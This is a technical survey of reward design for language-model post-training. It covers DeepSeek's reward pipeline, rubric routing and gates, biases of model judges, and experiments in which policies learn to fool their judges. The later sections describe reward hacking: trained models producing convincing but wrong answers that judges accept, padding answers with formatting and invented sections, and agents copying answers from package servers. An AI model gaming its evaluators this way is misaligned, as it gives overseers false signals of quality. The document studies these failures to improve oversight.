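| Newly built tasks | Difficulty and correctness, using solvers' attempts and an inspection agent | V4.1-Flash |
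| Length of reasoning | A penalty based on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) | Both |

### What DeepSeek claims and what it leaves out

DeepSeek credits the scale, diversity and verifiability of its generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. The overall gains are large. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash.

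This comparison can't confirm the explanation, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the data for the first stage of training. Before post-training, the new model already scored 79.4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 69.5 for the old one. DeepSeek's charts also show performance rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. To test the claim, DeepSeek would have to train two copies of the same starting model for the same time, one on the old tasks and one on the new, and its account of post-training includes no such experiment. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek says it left the training algorithms largely unchanged, but it remains the developer's own assessment.

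The post-training sections of the two reports also leave out most of the figures an auditor would want. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many tasks it built, what share failed inspection, how often the inspection agent was wrong or what success rate marked a task as suitably difficult. It also doesn't describe anyone checking the training tasks, the tests or the judge's scores by hand. For V4, it mentions the small set of human annotations but doesn't say how many there were or how people made them. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with an adapted version of the earlier V3.2 model's pipeline, so the V3.2 report may contain some of these details.

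Human annotators compared the finished V4-Pro's work with that of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese professional tasks, without knowing which model had produced each response. For a separate coding test, DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after quality filtering. It doesn't report what share of the training tasks passed its automated inspection, so readers can't tell whether that inspection was similarly strict.

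### Routing each criterion to a program or a judge

Routing sends each item to the check that fits it. V4 routes by task, using rules or tests for some tasks and the judge for others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that routes the separate criteria within a task and trains models to answer questions about images.

Suppose an image shows a railway timetable, and the question is when the next train leaves and why. One criterion is that the answer gives 14:35, and another is that it explains why the 14:10 doesn't run on Sundays. The system tags the time criterion for checking by a program. A language model copies out the time stated in the answer, and the program compares it with 14:35. Checking the explanation requires some understanding of language, so a judge scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

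The model that copies out the time isn't given the correct time, 14:35, so it can't fill it in when an answer lacks it. Neither model is given the timetable, because a model that could work out the answer itself might give credit for something the policy never wrote.

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary answers and false-positive rates on the four kinds of bad answer.

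| | Routing | Judge without the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant answer | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible answer | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Answer designed to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program makes no useful difference on ordinary answers. It helps modestly on the hostile answers, where 18% of the credit decisions were still wrong. That rate rose to 22.4% when Yu, Wang and colleagues also gave the scoring model the correct values and the image. The reference labels for ordinary answers came from a vote of several frontier models, so the 95% figure measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

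Routing can go wrong. Before any special training, the scoring model chose both the right route and the right program 82.0% of the time. Training it on labels the models chose by vote raised this to 100% on the test set.

### Gates and weighted sums

A gate requires an output to pass a check, however well it does elsewhere, and a weighted sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Yu, Wang and colleagues use both:

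reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of the criterion scores

Each gate is 0 or 1. The content gate is 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages. In the timetable example, suppose the time has a weight of 0.7 and the explanation 0.3. An answer with the wrong time and an excellent explanation would score 0.3 on the weighted sum alone, but the content gate reduces this to 0.

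Before applying the content gate, the researchers rescale each criterion's scores within a group of answers. A text with one copying error and a text with ten can both score above 0.9, so the raw scores differ too little to be of much use in training. After rescaling, whether an answer passes the gate depends partly on the other answers in its group. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 on an essential criterion becomes 0.33 in a group that ranges from 0.4 to 1, and the answer fails. In a group that ranges from 0.6 to 1, the same score becomes 0.5, and the criterion counts as partly met.

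The full system averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks after training on three datasets. Models trained on the final answer alone averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. These gains come from rubrics, routing, rescaling and gates together, so they don't show what routing contributes by itself. The researchers also selected each model's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods.

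Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, rely on a weighted sum without gates. Before training begins, language models write a rubric for each prompt and, where the prompt sets exact conditions such as a word limit, small programs that check them. During training, every answer receives a rubric score r, an overall quality score g from a judge and the share c of programs that it passes, all between 0 and 1. If the prompt has such programs, the reward is

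reward = (r + c + αg) ÷ (2 + α)

The number α controls how much the overall impression counts. The researchers reduce it during training because they expect specific requirements to matter more as the answers improve. Take an invented request for a letter of at most 200 words, with that limit as the only exact condition:

| Letter | r | g | c | Reward with α = 1 | Reward with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
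| Well written, 260 words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Dull, 190 words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With α = 1, good writing fully makes up for breaking the limit, while with α = 0 the short letter wins. A gate on the word limit would give the long letter no reward in either case, which makes sense for a form with fixed space but seems harsh for a letter of 201 words. Weng and colleagues' formula averages the scores, which they acknowledge doesn't resolve severe disagreement between them.

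They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of scores. Its average on three benchmarks rose from 40.3 before training to 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the rubric and overall scores, and 49.9 with the programs included. The programs added more than the overall score did, possibly because they could catch different kinds of errors, whereas the same language model produced both the rubric and overall scores. Their benefit also partly reflects the benchmarks, since two of the three test whether a model follows precise instructions. When the researchers used the scores to rank existing answers, the rubric and overall scores together reached 84.7, compared with 77.0 and 80.0 separately, so two scores from one model can still complement each other.

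Partial credit can have as strong an effect as full credit in group-relative training. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 earns 0.5 and the others earn 0. Its advantage is 3.87, the same as with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Weng and colleagues leave out that division, so in their training the answer would get half the advantage it would get with full credit.

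DeepSeek uses a weighted sum to control the length of V4.1-Flash's reasoning. Users can request an effort level, b, between 1 and 100, and training subtracts a penalty for long reasoning from the reward:

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × (reasoning length ÷ reference length)

The factor k(b) shrinks exponentially as b rises, so long reasoning is penalized less at high effort. C limits the total deduction. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and C is 0.3, a correct answer still scores at least 0.7, more than any wrong one. If C were above 1, a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. DeepSeek doesn't disclose the value of C it used. Because answers differ in length, the penalty can also produce a training signal from a group in which every answer is correct.

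In an experimental mode where several agents work as a team, the reward is the task score plus a bonus for delegating work and exchanging messages, minus a penalty for delay. The bonus alone could reward agents for sending each other useless messages. The delay penalty discourages this to some extent, but DeepSeek does not report the weights or any test of the separate terms.

### Two checks on 100,000 programs

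In an invented batch of 100,000 programs, 40,000 are correct. A judge accepts 95% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, while the tests accept 98% and 5%, respectively.

| Check | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 38,000 | 18,000 | 32.1% |
| Tests alone | 39,200 | 3,000 | 7.1% |
| Both as gates, independent errors | 37,240 | 900 | 2.4% |
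| Both as gates, shared errors | 37,240 | 3,000 | 7.5% |

If the errors are independent, the judge accepts 900 (30%) of the 3,000 wrong programs that pass the tests. In the last row, the judge accepts all 3,000 but still rejects 1,960 correct programs, so the accepted set has a slightly higher share of wrong programs than with the tests alone.

A second check helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. In this example, the judge accepts 95% of the correct programs, so it improves the accepted set only if it accepts fewer than 95% of the wrong programs that pass the tests. We can't tell whether it does from its 30% average acceptance rate over all wrong programs, because those that pass the tests are an unusual group and may look convincing to a judge as well.

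A judge that relies on the test results will share the tests' errors. A model that both writes the tests and judges may also make the same mistake in both roles, such as overlooking repeated numbers. DeepSeek uses separate agents to build, attempt and inspect its tasks, but it doesn't say whether they run on different models.

The share of wrong programs matters most if developers keep the accepted programs as examples to imitate. In group-relative training, the rejected programs affect the result too. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives a gap between the average advantage of correct programs and that of wrong ones of 1.88 with the tests alone, 1.89 with both gates and independent errors, and 1.80 with both gates and shared errors. Even a judge with independent errors hardly improves the average signal here, because it also rejects correct programs. It could still be worth using if it catches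 a fault that the tests would reward every time on a particular task.

Routing by task avoids these losses because programs that the tests can score never go to the judge. But the judge is then the only check on open-ended answers, where no test can correct its false positives.

### Where people can check such a pipeline

Before training, a reviewer can check each task specification by comparing the description with the environment and tests. The reviewer could start from the report that DeepSeek's planning agent already writes on each coding task.

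After scoring, a reviewer can sort the programs by whether the two checks agree. The table divides the 100,000 programs in this way.

| Judge | Tests | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accept | 38,140 (900 wrong) | 40,240 (3,000 wrong) |
| Accepts | Reject | 17,860 (17,100 wrong) | 15,760 (15,000 wrong) |
| Rejects | Accept | 4,060 (2,100 wrong) | 1,960 (none wrong) |
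| Rejects | Reject | 39,940 (39,900 wrong) | 42,040 (42,000 wrong) |

A sample of rejected programs can reveal tests that are too strict. The judge accepts 760 of the 800 correct programs that the tests reject, so it is better to sample from the rejected programs that the judge accepts. If the correct programs in the sample come mostly from a few tasks, the fault is probably in those tasks.

A reviewer can tell whether the judge is useful from disagreements in the other direction, where the tests accept a program and the judge rejects it. About half of these programs are wrong if the errors are independent, but none are wrong if the errors are shared. If a reasonable sample contains only correct programs, the judge is mostly discarding correct work.

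Reviewing only the disagreements between the two checks misses the errors they share. In the last column, all 3,000 wrong programs that pass the tests are among the 40,240 that both checks accept, so people also have to examine a sample of the accepted programs. The larger the sample, the rarer the errors they can expect to find. For agents, reviewers should read the record of the agent's actions as well as the final code, because an agent may have copied a correct answer from a package server. DeepSeek's system for running agents already logs every command and its result, and can replay a past session. DeepSeek built these logs to resume interrupted training and trace changes, but human reviewers could use them too.

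## Biases of model judges on fixed test sets

When a model judge is the only check on an open-ended answer, anything that influences the judge also affects the reward. A judge is biased if it consistently favours a feature that doesn't make an answer better, such as extra length. Researchers usually look for biases by giving the judge a fixed set of answer pairs and asking which answer in each pair is better.

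*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of model judges and the first to list their biases. The position and length of answers influenced the judges, which may also have preferred their own answers. The best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

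Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges from four companies: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so all five are well behind current models. There were three test sets:

- 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between pairs of answers
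- 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal
- 375 pairs that Soumik built to isolate particular biases

### Changing one feature at a time

In most of the purpose-built pairs the two answers have the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature − share where it picks the other answer

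If a judge picks the longer answer in 25 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 10, and calls the other 15 ties, its length score is +0.30.

Soumik tested for position bias by putting the same answer in both positions. No judge scored above 0.04 for bias, but this is an easy test. The judges in Zheng and colleagues' study also called identical answers a tie, yet when the two answers were only similar, even GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders just 65% of the time. Swapping two different answers is more revealing because it shows whether the verdict depends on the answers or their positions. Soumik did this on MT-Bench and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, so order affected many of its verdicts, although some of the reversals may have been random.

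To test for length bias, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. In 16 pairs the expanded answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored every pair by actual length. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer is better in these pairs, so a judge that simply disliked length would get them wrong.

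In the formatting test, one answer in each pair used headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |
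| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |

Three of the five judges favour longer answers, GPT-4o is close to neutral, and Claude favours shorter ones. But Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance unless Claude judged nearly all the other pairs to be ties. The formatting scores are mostly larger and are based on twice as many verdicts.

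Formatting might also help the reader, in which case favouring it wouldn't be a bias. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini Pro, 90% for Gemini Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points, so the gap is clear for Gemini Pro but not for Llama. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik left out a third person, who had picked the first answer all 30 times. Because the order was random, those picks split almost evenly between formatted and plain answers.

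The preference for formatting also depends on the subject. Claude picked the formatted answer every time for mathematics but showed no overall preference for creative writing, and Soumik accepts that structure may be a real advantage in technical answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this difficulty by giving the wrong answers typeset equations and step headings and leaving the correct ones in plain text, so a judge that picks the formatted answer is definitely wrong. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that most judges also favour answers in English over answers in other languages.

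### Which remedies helped

Soumik tried nine set-ups, including the plain prompt. In the table, "swap" means asking in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. "Reasoning" means asking the judge to analyse the answers step by step before it decides. "Combined" means adding a general rubric to the reasoning prompt and asking in both orders. The figures show how often the judge's verdict matched the human preference on MT-Bench or the correct choice on LLMBar.

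| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
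| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

On MT-Bench, the combined prompt worked best for three judges. It brought Gemini Flash to 71.0%, the highest figure in the study, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same prompt. Only three of the gains on MT-Bench remain significant after a correction for the 20 tests Soumik ran: Claude's with reasoning, Claude's with the combined prompt, and Gemini Flash's with the combined prompt. Changes of less than 4 or 5 points are too small to detect reliably with 400 comparisons.

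Swapping lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is always better and a tie is always an error. Extra ties could help on MT-Bench, because people called 24% of the comparisons ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties with the plain prompt. Reasoning was the safest choice, since it never lowered a judge's result on either set.

Better agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's formatting bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning reduced formatting bias to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, a step that doesn't depend on how a judge responds to instructions.

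Developers can also correct the verdicts afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases as overconfidence about identifiable groups of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family, and adjusts the judge's probabilities for those groups. In its tests, the adjustment reduced this overconfidence, even for groups the researchers hadn't specified, and made the judge's predictions more accurate.

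### Self-preference and better answers

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write better answers. Some of Soumik's pairs compare an answer from Gemini with one from Claude, but they can't distinguish between these explanations because the models wrote their answers independently, so one answer may be better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the judge's choices with an independent measure of quality:

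self-preference = share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share an independent panel awards to the same answers

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and, if anything, slightly undervalued its own. It preferred them 52.3% of the time, while the panel of three other models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Qwen would look biased if compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time when judging the same pairs.

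Chen and colleagues compared the panel with human annotators on 100 questions answered by a large and a small Llama model. The panel preferred the large model's answers 66% of the time and the annotators 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual questions, so the panel is a rough standard for measuring differences of two or three points.

A judge can wrongly favour its own answer only when that answer is worse, which often happens on questions the judge finds hard. On those questions, it may be unable to recognise the better answer, whoever wrote it, so a wrong vote for its own answer may not reflect self-preference, even if quality is measured perfectly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured how the vote changed.

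On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probability was 62.0% and the gap was 19.3 points, so some self-preference appears to be real. Across the study's 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after controlling for votes for other models' wrong answers.

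The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about model size. Chen and colleagues averaged over all questions and found much less self-preference in larger models. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and found that larger models often kept more of their self-preference after the control. A strong model gives fewer bad answers, so it could favour them heavily and still have a small average bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also reports several strong judges that recognise quality well but still favour their own answers.

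### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 single sentences. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Each model had recognisable habits, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

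Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.181. A further analysis of all ten found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, so the average doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

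Next, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and tested each selection under both labels. The same selection scored an average of 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had really chosen it. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

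The researchers found a similar effect with research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, so the direction of the effect can depend on the criterion.

In group-relative training, an authorship label that raises every score in a group by the same amount has no effect, because the calculation subtracts the group's average. The label matters if the group also contains another model's answers, or if an answer has to reach a fixed score. The simplest precaution is to leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, although the judge may still recognise the style.

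### A rubric test with 150 pairs

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, many with misleading surface features, and a rubric written by experts for each. Yu, Mou and colleagues annotated 150 of these pairs, 50 each for length, formatting and tone. They tested nine judges with and without a rubric. The table shows the accuracy of four of them in both cases.

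| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.84 |

Without a rubric, none of the nine judges averaged more than 0.54 accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance. The pairs were chosen to be misleading, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. An accuracy well below 0.5 suggests that the surface feature led the judge to prefer the wrong answer.

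The rubric helped every judge, whereas Soumik's general rubric, used alone, changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about two points. This is probably because Soumik's rubric listed qualities that apply to any answer, such as accuracy and clarity, while the rubrics in RubricBench come from the instructions for each question. Yu, Mou and colleagues don't specify who wrote the rubrics they used. If experts did, part of the gain comes from human knowledge of what each answer needed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that rubrics written by models worked considerably less well than those written by people, so a system that writes its own rubrics may gain less.

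Fifty pairs per bias are enough to establish only large effects. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy of 0.28 on formatting means 14 correct verdicts out of 50, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 17% to 42%. GPT-4o-Mini's improvement on formatting is a net gain of six pairs, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's average rise of 39 points over all 150 pairs is much too large to be chance, but most differences between judges or between biases are less certain. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* uses 500 items per bias, which reduces the margin of error at 50% accuracy from about 14 points to 4.

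### Answers that were not optimised for the judge

Another limit, which a larger test set wouldn't remove, is that no training had pushed the answers in any of these tests towards what the judge accepts. Reward hacking can make features that the judge favours common, even if they are rare in the test set.

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers in plain text but 60% of wrong answers with elaborate formatting. If 5% of the wrong answers in a test set have such formatting, the judge's false-positive rate is 12.5%. If training leads a model to use such formatting in 90% of its wrong answers, the rate on those answers is 55%. The judge hasn't changed, so its rate on the original test set is still 12.5%.

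## A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou measured how a judge's errors change when a policy trains on that judge's verdicts. The tasks were school mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, so a program could check every verdict. By the end of training, the judge accepted about 94% of the answers, but only about 20% were correct.

### The loop and the hidden answer key

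The main runs use Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, as both policy and judge. The questions come from GSM8K, a public set of word problems. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy answers 128 questions four times each, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question, the final answer and some working, but not the correct answer. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
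3. A program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question. If the judge accepts all four answers or none, the question gives no pair.
4. The policy trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization.

Suppose a policy must work out how many rolls a baker has after making 24, selling two thirds of them and baking 10 more. The answer is 18. One attempt calculates 24 × ⅔ = 16, then 16 + 10 = 26. The arithmetic is right, but 16 is the number of rolls sold, not the number left. Another attempt ignores the sale and gives 34. If the judge accepts 26 and rejects 34, training teaches the policy to favor 26 over 34, though both are wrong.

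Many training pairs probably contained two wrong answers. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones on the test questions, and only 20.9% of the answers were correct. So about 72% of the accepted answers and 97% of the rejected ones were wrong. If the training pairs followed these averages, both answers were wrong in about seven in ten.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for only the answer in a fixed format. With reasoning on, the Qwen models got between 76% and 88% right. Low accuracy leaves many wrong answers for the judge to accept, which makes the effect easy to measure but also larger than it would be in ordinary use on such simple problems.

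The held-out check compares final answers with GSM8K's answer key on 1,319 test questions not used in training. The training loop needs no human labels, but this check does because people wrote the key.

### A higher pass rate with the same accuracy

The table gives averages over three runs, which differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a run).

| | Before training | After training |
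|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that match the key | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that training had worked. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not measurably change.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the true answer key and left everything else the same. The judge–truth gap then moved by less than one point, so preference training alone doesn't inflate the judge's pass rate. Accuracy rose by only three points even with a perfect reward, which suggests that this short training run could not have taught the model much mathematics under any reward. The flat accuracy in the judge-rewarded run is therefore weaker evidence about the judge than the rising pass rate is.

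Because the same model answers and judges, the pass rate could rise because the model becomes a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies models that verify their own answers, calls the extreme case "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves almost everything. Zhou tested for this by having the untrained model judge the trained policy's answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. Because the judge had not changed, the wrong answers had become more convincing.

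The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic.

In other cases the policy does exploit presentation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a sweep of 16 training runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B learned to fill its answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. On 150 factual questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but a text match found the right answer in only 6.7%. Text matching can miss a paraphrase, but for the untrained model it gave a slightly higher figure than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had been shown the correct answers both in training and in this test, so a judge with an answer key can still be fooled. Su then switched to a five-line judging prompt and did not see the problem again.

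Zhou repeated the main experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat. The other two runs showed no inflation. In the three inflated runs, answers grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Because the same procedure can expose a judge's weakness in some runs and not others, a single run without inflation is poor evidence that the judge is safe to train against.

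### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the share of answers that are correct. The judge's pass rate combines the correct answers and the wrong answers that it accepts:

pass rate = a × true-positive rate + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

With the rates from before training, this gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate.

Subtracting a gives the judge–truth gap, with the false-negative rate equal to 1 minus the true-positive rate:

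gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

For the untrained model, the first term is 0.515 and the second is 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.008, so the gap is 0.507. Nearly all of it comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts. Training left *a* almost unchanged and raised the false-positive rate to about 0.9, which widened the gap.

The table compares the ceiling on the gap, 1 − a, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

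| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The ceiling is mostly arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. It could fail only if accuracy dropped during training. It also doesn't predict whether a policy's gap will grow toward it. To predict that, Zhou multiplies the share of wrong answers by the false-positive rate before training, which gives 0.515 for Qwen3-4B. This product is the first term of the gap, so it largely measures how big the gap already is. It did rank the settings correctly. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at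 the start, and its gap grew less than Qwen's.

With reasoning on, the gap across the Qwen runs was only about 0.09 to 0.13. Those runs are closer to normal practice and are the best reason not to treat the 94% figure as typical. But the gap was small mainly because most of the answers were right. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so it would overstate accuracy far more on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

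Zhou's programming test supports this. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to LiveCodeBench problems with reasoning on and got about 30% right, and its judge–truth gap was 27.5 points without any training. Zhou then imitated the pressure of training by generating 16 programs for each problem and keeping one that the judge accepted. The gap rose from 20 points for a single program (counted slightly differently from the 27.5) to 58.8 for the chosen programs, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

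The wording of the prompt strongly affected some judges of these programs. With the same programs and test results, Llama 3.1 8B understated the accuracy of the chosen programs by 10.6 points under a strict prompt and overstated it by 72.2 points under a more lenient one.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

If the policy had learned tricks that work only on Qwen, a judge from another company should catch them. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to other models not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the first of the three runs.

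| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, every judge accepted wrong answers at a higher rate. Llama's rate rose least, by about nine points, so some of what the policy learned may be specific to Qwen. But the panel of three families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% on average over the three runs. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that none of the three had accepted.

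If the three judges had erred independently, the chance that all of them accept a wrong answer would be the product of their separate rates, 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or about 0.47. The policy gave about 1,050 wrong answers, so the panel would have accepted about 497 of them, but it accepted 581.

The excess of 84 shows that the judges' errors overlap, but most of the failure comes from how many wrong answers each judge accepts. Even independent judges would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Overlap mattered more for the programming problems, where a different panel accepted 16.4% of wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected from independent judges.

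Zhou attributes the overlap to the judges' shared response to plausibility. In an invented example, half of all wrong answers are clumsy and each judge accepts 10% of them, while the other half are convincing and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall, and if their errors were independent, all three judges would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. Instead, all three accept 73% (0.9³) of the convincing answers and almost none of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% of all wrong answers. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, all three accept about 66% of them.

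A majority vote has the same weakness. Zhou proves that, under this model, more plausible answers are more likely to pass any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never hurts an answer. The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same kind of plausibility, so the result might not hold if a judge checked something else.

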